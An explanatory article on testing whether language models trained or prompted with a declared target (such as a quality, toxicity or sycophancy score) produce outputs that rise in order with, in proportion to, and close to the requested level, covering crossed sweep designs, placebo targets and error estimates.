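# Dose-response and monotonicity tests for language models conditioned on a declared target

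## What does it mean to give a language model a declared target?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train or prompt a model to aim for a stated level of some property of its output, such as a quality of 3 out of 5 or a low toxicity score. This level is the declared target, and the level later measured in the output is the realized outcome. Dose-response and monotonicity tests examine how the two are related. The tester runs the same prompts at several declared targets across the range (a target sweep), holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the realized outcomes rise in the same order as the targets, whether they rise in equal steps, and whether they are close to the levels requested.

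A model can take a target as input and still generate much the same text whatever the target is. Whether it does depends on how it was trained.

### Training on scored text

In the basic method, developers score a collection of texts, write each score beside its text, and train the model to predict the text given the score. A user then writes a score in the same place, and the model generates the kind of text that appeared beside that score in the training data. This is called conditioning, which means that the model's predictions depend on extra information that someone supplies.

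Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. If s stands for the source of a text, a model without source labels in effect predicts

P(next token | text so far) = Σₛ P(next token | text so far, s) · P(s | text so far).

The last factor depends on the text, so a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can shift the prediction towards Reddit. If the training data name the source, the user fixes s directly and the factor drops out. The same reasoning holds when s is a quality score. Labels let a user request good or bad text instead of getting a blend of the two weighted by the context. Castillo and colleagues trace the practice back to at least 2017. Its coarsest form has only two labels, a token for good text and a token for bad.

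In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a procedure on graded scores. They started with Open Assistant, a public set of conversations with human ratings of each response. They kept seven of the rated attributes and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9, so each response has a string that begins, for example, "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

The first step was to train an attribute prediction model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs the string of scores. In the second step, this model labelled Open Assistant and a much larger collection of about 349,000 conversations that had no such ratings, and its scores became the targets for later training. Predicted scores were also preferred to human ones because crowd ratings are noisy and some annotators are stricter than others. Switching to predicted scores raised the final model from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT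 3.5's score on a set of 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The third step, attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, uses the same material in a different order. The labeller had received prompt, response and then scores. The new model receives the prompt, then the scores, then the response, and its loss counts only the tokens of the response:

loss = −E[ Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ],

where x is the prompt, t the scores and yᵢ the i-th token of the response. The loss falls when the model gives high probability to the response that in fact stood beside those scores. It depends on existing text only. At no point does it compare a newly generated response with the score that a user requested, so any match between the two is an indirect product of training, and someone has to check for it separately.

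The optional fourth step is closer to such a check. Dong and colleagues sampled new responses with the quality target set to its maximum of 9, scored them with the labeller, and fine-tuned the model again on the responses paired with the scores they received. A response that scored 6 instead of the requested 9 therefore became a training example for 6. The gain on the same benchmark was small, about half a percentage point.

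*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) dropped that step and replaced the 0–9 scale with one from 0 to 4. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, following written descriptions of each level. For complexity, 0 means language that children can follow and 4 means text that an expert could have written. These descriptions matter for testing because they define what a target of 3 means, but annotators do not always agree on how to apply them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected a second dataset with at least three annotators per response and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. After filtering, it reached 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for complexity. A complexity target of 3 is therefore less clearly defined than a helpfulness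 target of 3, regardless of which model is tested.

### Three claims about one curve

Let x be a prompt, t the declared target, y the output that the model generates from both, and m(y) the realized outcome, a number that an evaluator (a person, a rule or another model) assigns to y. The target-versus-realized curve is

f(t) = E[m(y) | t],

the average of m(y) over a fixed set of prompts and over the randomness in generation. If a model takes several targets at once, as SteerLM does, t is the one that moves while the others stay put. The tester chooses t independently of the prompt. In training data the two can go together, since hard questions may attract poorer answers, and a sweep on fixed prompts breaks that link. And f is an average: f(2) = 2 holds even if half the outputs score 0 and the other half score 4.

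Some dials on a language model are not declared targets at all. Activation steering, one of the alternatives that Castillo and colleagues compare with their own method, changes the numbers that pass between the model's layers during generation. In its simplest form the user picks a direction, say one associated with politeness, and a multiplier α for how far to push along it. Doubling α doubles the push. It does not request twice as much politeness, or any amount of politeness, because α has the units of the model's internal numbers. A tester can ask whether politeness rises with α, but there is no sense in which an output at α = 4 hits or misses the mark. (Someone could measure politeness at each α and use the results as a conversion table. A user of the table would then request a level of politeness, and that request would be a declared target.)

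With a declared target, "the model follows the target" can mean three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

The weakest claim is that f is monotonic, meaning that f(t′) is at least as high as f(t) whenever t′ is higher than t. A second claim is that f is proportional, meaning that equal steps in t give equal steps in f, so f(t) = a + bt for constants a and b. Everyday usage would also require a = 0, but the looser sense is the useful one here. The last claim is that f(t) is close to t. One version of the targeting error is the average of |f(t) − t| over the targets.

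Three invented curves on a 0–4 scale show how the claims come apart.

| Declared target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| Curve B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Curve C | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.26 |

Curve A is ordered but far from proportional. Nearly all of its rise happens between targets 2 and 3, as if the model had one switch. Curve B rises by exactly half a point per step but is still a full point off target at both ends. Curve C has the smallest average gap between output and target, yet the model produces slightly less when asked for 2 than when asked for 1. A small average gap therefore doesn't guarantee order, but a curve cannot reverse if every gap is smaller than half the distance between neighbouring targets.

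If f(t) = 3 at every target, the curve never falls and its steps are all equal (to zero), so it meets the first two definitions even though the target has no effect. A report of an ordered or proportional curve should therefore also give its reachable range, the span of outcomes that changing the target can produce. The number of target levels matters too. In the model of Castillo and colleagues, a user can mark a feature of the text only as present or absent. Such a control can pass or fail a test of order, but a test of proportionality is uninformative because two points always lie on a straight line.

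Proportionality also depends on the scale. Wang and colleagues describe the HelpSteer2 scores as ordinal, meaning that 3 is more than 2 and 2 is more than 1, but the two steps may not be the same size. Whether steps in f are equal therefore depends partly on how the annotation guidelines divided the range.

SteerLM's own sweep illustrates these distinctions. Dong and colleagues took the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, set the toxicity target to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and scored the responses with the Perspective API, a separate toxicity classifier. The average scores were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. They rise with the target but not in proportion to it, since more than half of the total rise comes in the first of three equal steps. The scores can't show how close the responses came to their targets, because the targets use the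 labeller's scale of 0 to 9 and the classifier uses a different one. The averages also have no margins of error, and the last two differ by less than 0.01, so the evidence that toxicity rises between targets 6 and 9 is weaker than it looks.

The HelpSteer demonstration gives an idea of how far a declared target can move a model's output. Raising the verbosity target increased the mean response length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity target moved the reading level from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1, a little over half a school year, although the written descriptions on the complexity scale range from children's language to the language of lawyers and scientists. The reading-level formula uses only sentence length and syllables, so it may miss some of the change. Still, a user might not notice such a small difference in reading level.

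### The comparison with a dose

In toxicology and pharmacology, the dose-response relationship describes how the size of an effect depends on how much of a substance an organism receives. Calabrese (2016), in *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine*, dates the experimental work to the 1880s, when Robert Koch measured how long anthrax spores survived in various disinfectants. Trevan later introduced the LD50, the dose that kills half of an exposed population, and with it the practice of plotting the percentage of animals that respond at each dose. Researchers have argued ever since over the shape of the curve at low doses. Some expect a threshold below which nothing happens, and others expect a straight line down to zero. Still others, including Calabrese, defend a curve that changes direction. For example, Hugo Schulz found in the 1880s that formic acid speeds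 up fermentation by yeast at low doses but halts it at higher ones. Comparing one dose with none would not have revealed these patterns, and tests of language models mainly borrow the practice of trying many levels.

In Trevan's plot, each animal either dies or survives, and the curve is smooth because animals differ in how much they tolerate. Prompts can behave similarly. When Dong and colleagues gave SteerLM the prompt "Tell me a joke", it replied at humor targets of 6 and below that it didn't know any, but told one at 9. If prompts switch at different targets, the average response across them can rise steadily even though no single prompt's response does.

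In other respects, a declared target is only loosely comparable to a dose. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* defines a dose as the amount of an agent that somebody administers, and distinguishes it from the concentration then measured in the system. A declared target is neither. Writing "toxicity:9" into a prompt is a request, and it works only to the extent that training tied that string to a kind of text. A target of zero is still a request, unlike a dose of zero, which means no treatment, so the closest equivalent to an untreated control is a prompt with no target. One advantage of a declared target is that it can share a scale with its outcome. We can then ask how close the two are, which would make no sense for a dose in milligrams and a percentage of dead animals.

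### Why the top setting is not enough

Users mostly want good output, so developers mostly evaluate at the top of the scale. Dong and colleagues, for example, ran their main comparison with quality and helpfulness fixed at 9. Such a result gives only one point on the curve. On a scale that ends at 4, f(4) = 3.5 could come from a curve that climbs from 0.5 to 3.5 or from one that stays at 3.5 throughout.

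Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, adapted the Decision Transformer, a method from return-conditioned agents, to customer-service and booking dialogues. They computed the return of each response (its total reward), sorted the returns into bins, and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a model to generate the response given the token, and at test time they always supplied the token of the top bin. The reward was 1 if a response was similar enough in meaning to the human agent's and 0 otherwise, so there were two bins.

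They also trained a baseline model on only the high-return responses, with no token. On one dataset, with most of the training data in use, the conditioned model's average reward was 0.321 and the baseline's was 0.307. With a larger base model, the averages were 0.334 and 0.331. On a second dataset the baseline scored higher, 0.179 to 0.171. The conditioned model did better when data were scarce. But a model with no target can evidently score about as well as one with its target set to the maximum, so a high score alone is not evidence that the target caused it.

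A more useful comparison in the same study is with a third model, trained on all the responses without tokens. It earned 0.285 on the first dataset, while the conditioned model earned 0.321. If the conditioned model had ignored its token, the two should have scored about the same. Similarly, in SteerLM, adding human scores to otherwise unlabelled training data raised the model from 79.7% to 96.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Both gaps suggest that the label influences the output, but the evidence is indirect because each compares two separately trained models, and neither shows how the model performs at other targets. The direct test, which needs no second model, is to request the bottom bin on the same prompts and see whether the reward drops.

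## How is a sweep set up so that only the target changes?

Running the same prompts again with the target set to the bottom of the scale is a small target sweep, with one model and two levels. It is informative because the prompts stay the same. If they changed with the target, a model that doesn't use the target at all could still get a perfect result.

### Why every prompt runs at every target

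Suppose a test set contains 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, each with a reference answer and a quality label. The answers to the easy questions have the label 8 and the answers to the hard ones have the label 4. The tester uses these labels as targets, and the model produces answers of quality 8 on the easy prompts and 4 on the hard ones. Every outcome matches its target. The tester then runs each prompt with the other target as well, and gets these average outcomes:

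| | Target 4 | Target 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 8 | 8 |
| Hard prompts | 4 | 4 |
| All prompts | 6 | 6 |

The original run covered only two of the four combinations, easy at 8 and hard at 4. In the full table, quality depends on the question and not on the target. Difficulty was a confounder, a variable correlated with both the target and the outcome, which made the target appear to affect the outcome.

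Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, express this problem in two formulas. With y for the output, t for the target and z for the confounder, they are

p(y | t) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) · p(z | t)

p(y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) · p(z).

The upper formula describes outputs that happen to appear with target t. In the example, every prompt with target 8 is easy, so p(easy | 8) = 1 and the hard prompts drop out of the sum. The lower formula describes what happens when someone sets the target to t regardless of z, which is what "do" means. Both kinds of prompt then count in their usual proportions. Hu and Li work with existing collections of text, where nobody set the attribute, so they have to estimate the second quantity indirectly. A tester with access to the model can choose t. If the tester runs the same list of prompts at every target, z has the same distribution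 at each target, and the two formulas agree. Using the same list also balances properties of the prompts that nobody thought to measure.

In real training data, the target can be correlated with the rest of the input. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to write headlines for news articles, with a control code (a word in front of the input) that requested a short or a long headline. In the training data, a classifier that saw only the article guessed the length category of its headline correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "long". Longer articles tended to have long headlines, and articles on niche topics, such as a weather-drone service, tended to have short ones.

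Chai and colleagues then ran every test article with both codes. The model produced the requested length in 89.6% of cases when the code matched the length of the article's real headline, and in 64.1% when it didn't. Testing each article only with its matching code would therefore have given a control rate of about 90%. With the opposite code, the model still wrote a headline of the article's original length 35.9% of the time, so switching the code lowered that share by about 54 percentage points. The drop would have been 0 points if the code had no effect and 100 if the model always followed it.

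(The swapped outputs can also serve as training data. Chai and colleagues generated a text for each code that an input did not originally have, discarded those with the wrong attribute according to a classifier or rule, and retrained the model. Success over all the codes rose from 78.0% to 82.5% for headlines and from 76.5% to 87.1% for sentences in reviews of scientific papers.)

In a crossed design, every prompt runs at every target. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) used one in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, with ten control values, from 0 to 9, and 300 queries for each of five attributes: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They had GPT-4-turbo write the queries and instructed it that each should allow ten responses of different intensity.

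That instruction matters because some prompts can't be answered at every level. A model can do little to give an expert-level answer to "What is 7 + 5?", and including many such prompts would flatten the curve regardless of what the model had learned. Chai and colleagues met this problem with review sentences. One of their codes requested a remark on the rebuttal process, but not every review has anything to say about that, and they point out that forcing the model to include one may lead it to write something false. Selecting flexible prompts avoids the problem, but the result then applies only to flexible prompts.

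### Why 4,000 outputs are not 4,000 measurements

On a scale from 0 to 9, a sweep might use the targets 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. With 200 prompts and four samples of each prompt at each target, the model writes 200 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 outputs, or 800 per target. The four outputs for a prompt share whatever is peculiar to that prompt, so the 800 are not independent measurements. In the extreme case, where the model gives the same answer to each prompt all four times, the 800 outputs provide no more information than 200 would.

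Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger supply of possible questions. In his framework the variance of an average score is

(B + W/K) / n,

where n is the number of prompts and K the number of samples per prompt. B is the variance between prompts, that is, how much their true average scores differ, and W is the variance among repeated samples of the same prompt. Extra samples shrink only the second term. Extra prompts shrink both.

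Suppose B = 2.25 and W = 1, which are invented but plausible values. The average at one target then has a standard error (the typical chance error in an estimate) of √((2.25 + 1/4)/200) = 0.112. Treating the 800 outputs as independent would give √(3.25/800) = 0.064, which is far too small.

A sweep mostly needs the differences between targets, and the crossed design helps because it compares each prompt with itself. If a question gets good answers at every target, its advantage cancels in the subtraction. If the prompts' true averages have a variance of 2.25 at each of two targets and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the true difference between the targets has a variance across prompts of 2 × 2.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. This variance replaces B in the formula, and W is doubled because there is sampling noise at both targets.

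| Estimate | Prompts | Samples each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at one target | 200 | 4 | 0.112 |
| Average at one target | 200 | unlimited | 0.106 |
| Average at one target | 400 | 4 | 0.079 |
| Difference, same prompts at both targets | 200 | 4 | 0.084 |
| Difference, same prompts at both targets | 200 | 1 | 0.120 |
| Difference, separate prompts for each target | 200 per target | 4 | 0.158 |

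If each target had its own set of prompts, matching the precision of 200 shared prompts would take more than 700 prompts per target. Repeated samples also help more when estimating differences than averages, because sharing prompts cancels most of the variation between them and leaves sampling noise as a larger share of the error. Treating all outputs as independent gives 0.090 for the difference, which is close to the correct 0.084 only by coincidence. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the correct figure would be 0.117, but this calculation would still give 0.090.

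*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two conditions. The paper compares six language models on the same 1,497 questions, but the same method can compare targets. On the same data, the F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the leftover noise, was 4.45 when the analysis accounted for which scores belonged to the same question and 2.90 when it did not.

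Sometimes even the prompts are not independent. If a tester produces 200 prompts by filling 20 templates with ten topics each, the effective number may be closer to 20. When Miller allowed for shared passages in a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the estimated error tripled. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual margins of error, which rely on a normal approximation, are unsafe below a few hundred datapoints and when questions come in groups. By that standard, a test with 200 independent prompts is borderline, and one with 20 templates is well below the threshold.

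### Holding the rest fixed

The system prompt, maximum output length, model version and sampling temperature should be the same at every target. Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove noise, unless the model will also run at zero in use. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, which can change the shape of the curve in a sweep. Suppose the model's only choice is whether to tell a joke, and the probability of a joke at the five targets is 0.30, 0.38, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.62. Normal sampling shows a steady rise. At temperature zero, the model never jokes at the first three targets and always jokes at the last two, so a proportional response looks like a sudden jump.

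Using the same random numbers across runs can remove some of the noise without changing the temperature. At each step of generation, the sampler combines the model's probabilities with random numbers to pick a token. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave the models they compared the same random numbers, which in practice means the same random seed. This leaves the distribution of each model's outputs unchanged, and it lowers the variance of the difference between paired scores if those scores are positively correlated. On three benchmarks, the method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

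The same method can compare two targets on one model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the variance falls for one-token answers if the two sets of probabilities are similar enough, and neighbouring targets may well satisfy this. The gain on long outputs is less certain, since the two texts may have little in common after they first diverge. When they compared more than two models by pairwise judgements, where an evaluator picks the better of two outputs, the ranking could depend on whether the outputs shared random numbers, even with unlimited data. Average scores do not have this problem, but Zhou and colleagues scored their outputs through pairwise judgements by GPT-4, so a tester who copies that approach should decide on the seeds in advance and report them.

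### Which levels to request

A sweep should start with the levels that appeared in training, because the model had examples from which to learn what each one means. A level can be well inside the training range and still be rare, so a report should give the number of training examples for each level.

Requesting levels between the trained ones tests whether the model treats the target as a quantity or as a set of unrelated labels. The target's format determines which levels a tester can request. Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues (2019), in *Controllable Sentence Simplification*, trained a model to simplify sentences to a requested ratio, such as 0.8 of the original length. They rounded the ratios to steps of 0.05, capped them at 2, and added a separate token to the vocabulary for each of the 40 values. Such a model has no token for 0.82, and it has to learn from the data alone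 that the token for 0.80 belongs between those for 0.75 and 0.85. If the target is an ordinary number in the prompt, the tester can request 4.5 on a scale of whole numbers, and decimals have at least appeared in the model's training data. A developer who controls the training can also leave out all examples at level 5 and then request that level.

Testing levels beyond the trained range shows what happens when a user asks for more than the data contained. Such requests are routine for return-conditioned agents, which choose actions in a game or simulation after being told their return-to-go, the total reward they should obtain from the present step on. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, note that evaluations usually enter a very high value and report the result. They instead swept the range, with targets at intervals of 100 and 30 runs at each. On HalfCheetah,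 a simulated running robot, existing methods obtained almost the same return whatever the target.

Low targets can also cause problems. Martin and colleagues applied ratios of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 to all their test sentences, and 0.25 could produce ungrammatical text. A tester who plots only the realized ratio would miss this, because an ungrammatical sentence can still have the requested length.

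When a model has several targets, the result of sweeping one can depend on the values chosen for the others. Martin and colleagues could hold the length token at 1.00 while varying the tokens for paraphrasing and complexity, so that the model did not simplify sentences merely by cutting words. Fixing the other targets can also create unusual combinations. Quality and helpfulness ratings tend to rise together in training data, so a sweep of quality from 0 to 9 with helpfulness fixed at 9 starts with a combination that is very rare in that data. Repeating the sweep with helpfulness fixed at two or three different values would show whether the result depends on it.

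Targets can also be phrases. Zhou and colleagues tested some instructions that used expressions such as "a little bit angry" and "very angry". The tester assumes the order of such phrases, so a dip in the curve may mean only that the model orders two of them differently.

### Controls

The natural comparison is a run with no target, which works well if the model often saw training examples without one. If it always saw a target, leaving it out creates an unfamiliar input. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined this with artificial languages in which the researchers knew the hidden source of every text. Models trained with source labels were worse at inferring the source from the text. This hardly mattered when the prompt was long and informative, but they did worse when it was short and had no label. So if a model scores 5 at target 8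 and 3 with no target, the target may not have raised the score, and the model may just handle a missing target badly.

A meaningless target of the same form, such as "florp:8" in place of "quality:8", avoids that problem. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a study of a small model trained on French, shows why such a placebo is needed. Adding a block of French–English vocabulary to English test questions seemed to improve the scores by 5 to 9 points, but the original comparison had not held the answer template constant. When the researchers did so, the gain shrank to 2.33 points. A block of random, unrelated vocabulary gave a gain of 2.60, so the content of the block had contributed nothing.

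İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, turns this into a two-step rule to study whether small code models can learn from error messages. The real content must first beat a baseline with no intervention, then a placebo of the same form. Judged by a preliminary set of tests, the models solved 10 of 40 difficult programming tasks with real information about their errors and 12 with the placebo. The counts are small and İşcan did not test whether the two conditions are equivalent, but the results gave no grounds for crediting the content.

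In a sweep, the placebo should have its own levels. The tester runs "florp:0" to "florp:8" on the same prompts and plots a second curve. If this curve is flat, the numbers alone have no effect. If it rises, perhaps because larger numbers in that position lead to longer answers, only the real curve's extra rise can be attributed to the word "quality".

A placebo string has to be new to the model, because a string that looks like gibberish to a reader can still carry meaning the model learned in training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compares training with each document's web address placed in front of it to training with each address replaced by a scrambled code. The average benchmark score was 56.7 in both cases. The codes worked as well as the addresses because they still grouped documents by source.

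Even an untrained label will have some effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a trained label with two untrained ones, one copied from the word "thing" and the other made of random numbers. The researchers measured how much of each label's shift in the model's internal activations a random typed token could reproduce. Depending on the model, a typical random token reproduced 77 to 100% of the shift from the copied label and 45 to 98% of the shift from the random one, but only 12 to 40% of the shift from the trained label. An untrained label's effect therefore comes mostly from its presence in the prompt. Comparing against a placebo label, rather than a run with no target, separates this effect from that of the label's meaning.

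Two more controls concern scoring. The evaluator, human or model, should not know the target, because someone who reads "quality:8" above an answer may rate it more generously. The target usually sits in the prompt, so the evaluator needs a copy of the prompt without it, and the outputs from different targets should arrive in random order. (Who the evaluator should be is a separate question.)

The output itself can also reveal the target. If an answer opens with "Here is a reply of quality 8", the tester should delete that sentence before scoring. An output that contains nothing else should not count as a success, but dropping it without reporting it is also risky, because if such outputs are more common at high targets, the averages at different targets will no longer cover the same prompts. One solution is to give these outputs the lowest score and report their number at each target.

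### Swapping the target on a fixed text

The crossed design already contains the most direct form of target swap, which regenerates the output after changing only the target. A second form generates nothing. The tester takes an existing text y, written by a person or a model, and computes its probability under two targets. The result is the difference

Δ = log p(y | x, t) − log p(y | x, t′).

Computing Δ takes two passes through the model, with no sampling noise and no need to evaluate new outputs. If the model has learned to associate quality labels with text quality, Δ should be positive when y is a good text, t is high and t′ is low.

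Bayes' rule gives the exact meaning of this number. The probability that target t goes with the text is

p(t | x, y) = p(y | x, t) · p(t | x) / p(y | x).

Writing the same for t′, dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

log [ p(t | x, y) / p(t′ | x, y) ] = Δ + log [ p(t | x) / p(t′ | x) ].

The left side is a classifier's log-odds that a text goes with one target rather than the other. The last term is the log-odds based on the prompt alone. In a crossed design, both targets are equally common for each prompt, so that term is zero and Δ equals the classifier's log-odds. A Δ of 3, for example, means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of t. Any model that accepts a target therefore contains such a classifier, whether or not anyone trained one.

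A good implied classifier does not guarantee that the model's own texts change much, because Δ depends on the ratio of two probabilities and not on their size. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Score | Probability at target 8 | Probability at target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 98% | 98% |
| Poor | 2 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of target 8 for the good answer and 19 to 1 in favour of target 2 for the poor one, so the implied classifier assigns 95% to the correct target in both cases. But the model gives the ordinary answer 98% of the time at both targets. The average score is 5.05 at target 8 and 4.95 at target 2, a difference of only 0.1, while the user requested a difference of 6.

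The discrepancy is easier to produce in longer texts because Δ is a sum over all the tokens. A shift of 0.02 per token adds up to 4 over 200 tokens, or odds of about 55 to 1. But if the model always picks the most probable token, a shift of 0.02 per token may never change its choice, in which case the two outputs will be identical.

Chai and colleagues provide some evidence that trained models contain unused information of this kind. One of their comparison methods took a model trained with control codes, used Bayes' rule to compute the classifier it implied, and applied that classifier during generation to favour words that fitted the code. The share of outputs with the requested attribute rose from 78.0% to 82.7% for headlines and from 68.1% to 77.9% for search advertisements. The gain suggests that the model contained more information about the attribute than its ordinary outputs reflected.

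The likelihood comparison is still useful for diagnosis. If Δ is near zero even on texts that differ greatly in quality, the model has probably not learned what the target means, and a sweep of generated outputs is unlikely to show much effect. If Δ is large but the sweep is flat, the model has learned something about the target that does not affect its outputs.

### Changing the target partway through

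A third kind of swap changes the target partway through an output. The tester generates the first half of an answer at target 8, then has the model finish it twice, once at 8 and once at 4. Both versions share the first half, so the tester sends only the second halves to the evaluator. This shows whether the target still affects the text after it has begun.

Changing the target partway through a text will often have less effect than changing it at the start. A well-written first half is evidence that the whole text is good, and the model predicts the next words from that evidence as well as from the target. Hu and Li describe a related problem in a different type of model, one that reconstructs existing texts from a compressed summary. Because a training text already has the attribute, the summary can encode it, and the model can learn to reconstruct the text without using the attribute label.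 A partway swap with no effect may therefore mean that the first half outweighed the new target, even if the model follows a target well when it is set at the start. Swapping at several points, for instance after 10, 50 and 200 tokens, would show where the target's influence fades.

A return-conditioned agent's target is its return-to-go, which covers only future reward and so falls as the agent collects rewards. The agent sees a window of recent steps with the return-to-go at each, so if the tester raises only the latest value, it contradicts the earlier ones. Yang and Zhang avoid this by adding the same amount to every return-to-go in the window, and they also use such shifts in training. A conversation that states a target on every turn raises the same issue. The tester can rewrite the targets on earlier turns or leave them as they were, but these are different experiments, because leaving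 them means the result also includes the model's reaction to a user who changes their mind.

### What a swap identifies

Swapping the declared target in a crossed design identifies the target's average effect for the prompts, target wording and sampling settings used. Because nothing else changes, any difference in outcomes is due to the target or to chance. The result may not carry over to other kinds of prompts.

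A sweep doesn't show how an individual output would have changed under a different target. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time at target 4 and half the time at target 8. One sampler might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" below 0.5 at both targets, so changing the target would change no answers. Another might answer "yes" below 0.5 at target 4 and above 0.5 at target 8, so changing the target would change every answer. Sampling outputs at the two targets can't distinguish these samplers, however many outputs are drawn. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make this point about interventions on language models in general in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They address it by assuming a particular sampling mechanism, which adds a random bonus to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. They can then take an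 existing text, infer bonuses that would have produced it, and regenerate it after a change to the model. A tester can do the same with a changed target to show what a particular answer would have become, as long as they state the assumption.

Swapping the target does not reveal the model's internal mechanism. If quality rises from 4 to 7 between the lowest and the highest target, the model may have learned a general scale of quality or a separate habit for each label. If the evaluator prefers long answers, the model may have learned only that high labels go with long answers. Testing untrained levels and a placebo target can rule out some of these explanations, but researchers would have to examine the model's activations to identify the mechanism.

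## How close does the realized outcome come to the target?

A target swap can show that the declared target affects the output, but a user who requests 60 also wants a result near 60. To check this, the tester plots realized outcomes against declared targets.

### Reading the curve

The target goes on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, with the same scale on both. Outcomes that equal their targets fall on the diagonal, those that are too high fall above it, and those that are too low fall below it.

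Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, built a control for character traits such as sycophancy, meaning flattery and eager agreement. A user requests an average score between 0 and 100, and a second model scores the responses by a written rubric. On Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, four requests gave these results:

| Requested sycophancy | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 12.9 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 80.5 |
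| Gap | −7.1 | −2.9 | −3.7 | +0.5 |

The least-squares line through these points (the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from them) is

outcome = −8.8 + 1.11 × target.

The slope means that each additional point requested raised the outcome by 1.11 points on average. The intercept, −8.8, is the line's value at a target of 0. It sets the height of the line but is not a forecast for that target, because no response can score below 0. The line meets the diagonal near 80 and runs below it at lower targets, so the responses were mostly less sycophantic than requested. The targeting error, the average size of the four gaps, is 3.55. The average of the signed gaps is −3.3, so nearly all of the error is in one direction.

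A slope below 1 means the outcomes differ by less than the targets do. If targets from 20 to 80 give outcomes from 40 to 60, the slope is one third. The outcome can still equal the target at 50, so a tester who requested only 50 would find no error.

The slope and intercept can also hide flat stretches. Suppose the four targets give outcomes of 20, 20, 80 and 80. The fitted line has a slope of 1.2 and an intercept of −10, which is close to the Qwen line. But this model produces only two distinct outcomes, and changing the target from 20 to 40 does not change the outcome. A report should therefore show the points as well as the line.

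The reachable range, here from 12.9 to 80.5, can have gaps. In *ColorRef* (2026), a model revises a color in response to verbal feedback. Along the red axis, "somewhat" shifted the color by about 5 units and "much" by about 76, so a user who wanted a shift of 30 had no suitable word. When the instruction gave exact coordinates instead, 188 of 196 responses were within 0.01 of them.

The range is also narrow if a model shows the property strongly without any request. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a study of activation steering, classifies a trait as "natural" if its score averages at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rises by no more than 10 points at the strongest setting.

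Some studies of graded control don't measure how close the outcome comes to the target. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted models to write at five levels of properties such as humor and formality. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts for each prompt in pairs, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the intended one. For one property in stories, Gemma-3-12B's average correlation rounded to 1.00. Its texts were almost always in the right order, but ranks don't measure distance, so five texts that barely differ could get the same score. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), traits rise monotonically with a steering coefficient, but the coefficient is not a declared target, so the plot has no diagonal where the outcome equals the target.

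### When the mean is exact and every output is wrong

Suppose the target is 50, and three models each have an average outcome of 50. On every prompt, Model A scores 20 half the time and 80 half the time. Model B always scores 20 on half of the prompts and always scores 80 on the other half. Model C scores 50 every time.

| | Error of the overall mean | Average error of each prompt's mean | Average error of single outputs |
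|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Model B | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three points lie on the diagonal, although models A and B never produce a response near 50. The error can only grow or stay the same from left to right in the table, because averaging lets high and low scores cancel. Testers therefore need to state what they averaged before calculating the gap between outcome and target.

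For squared errors, the relation is exact:

E[(m(y) − t)² | t] = (f(t) − t)² + Var(m(y) | t).

The left side is the average squared error of a single output. The right side contains the squared error of the mean output and the variance of the outputs around that mean. A method can reduce the squared error of the mean to zero without reducing the variance.

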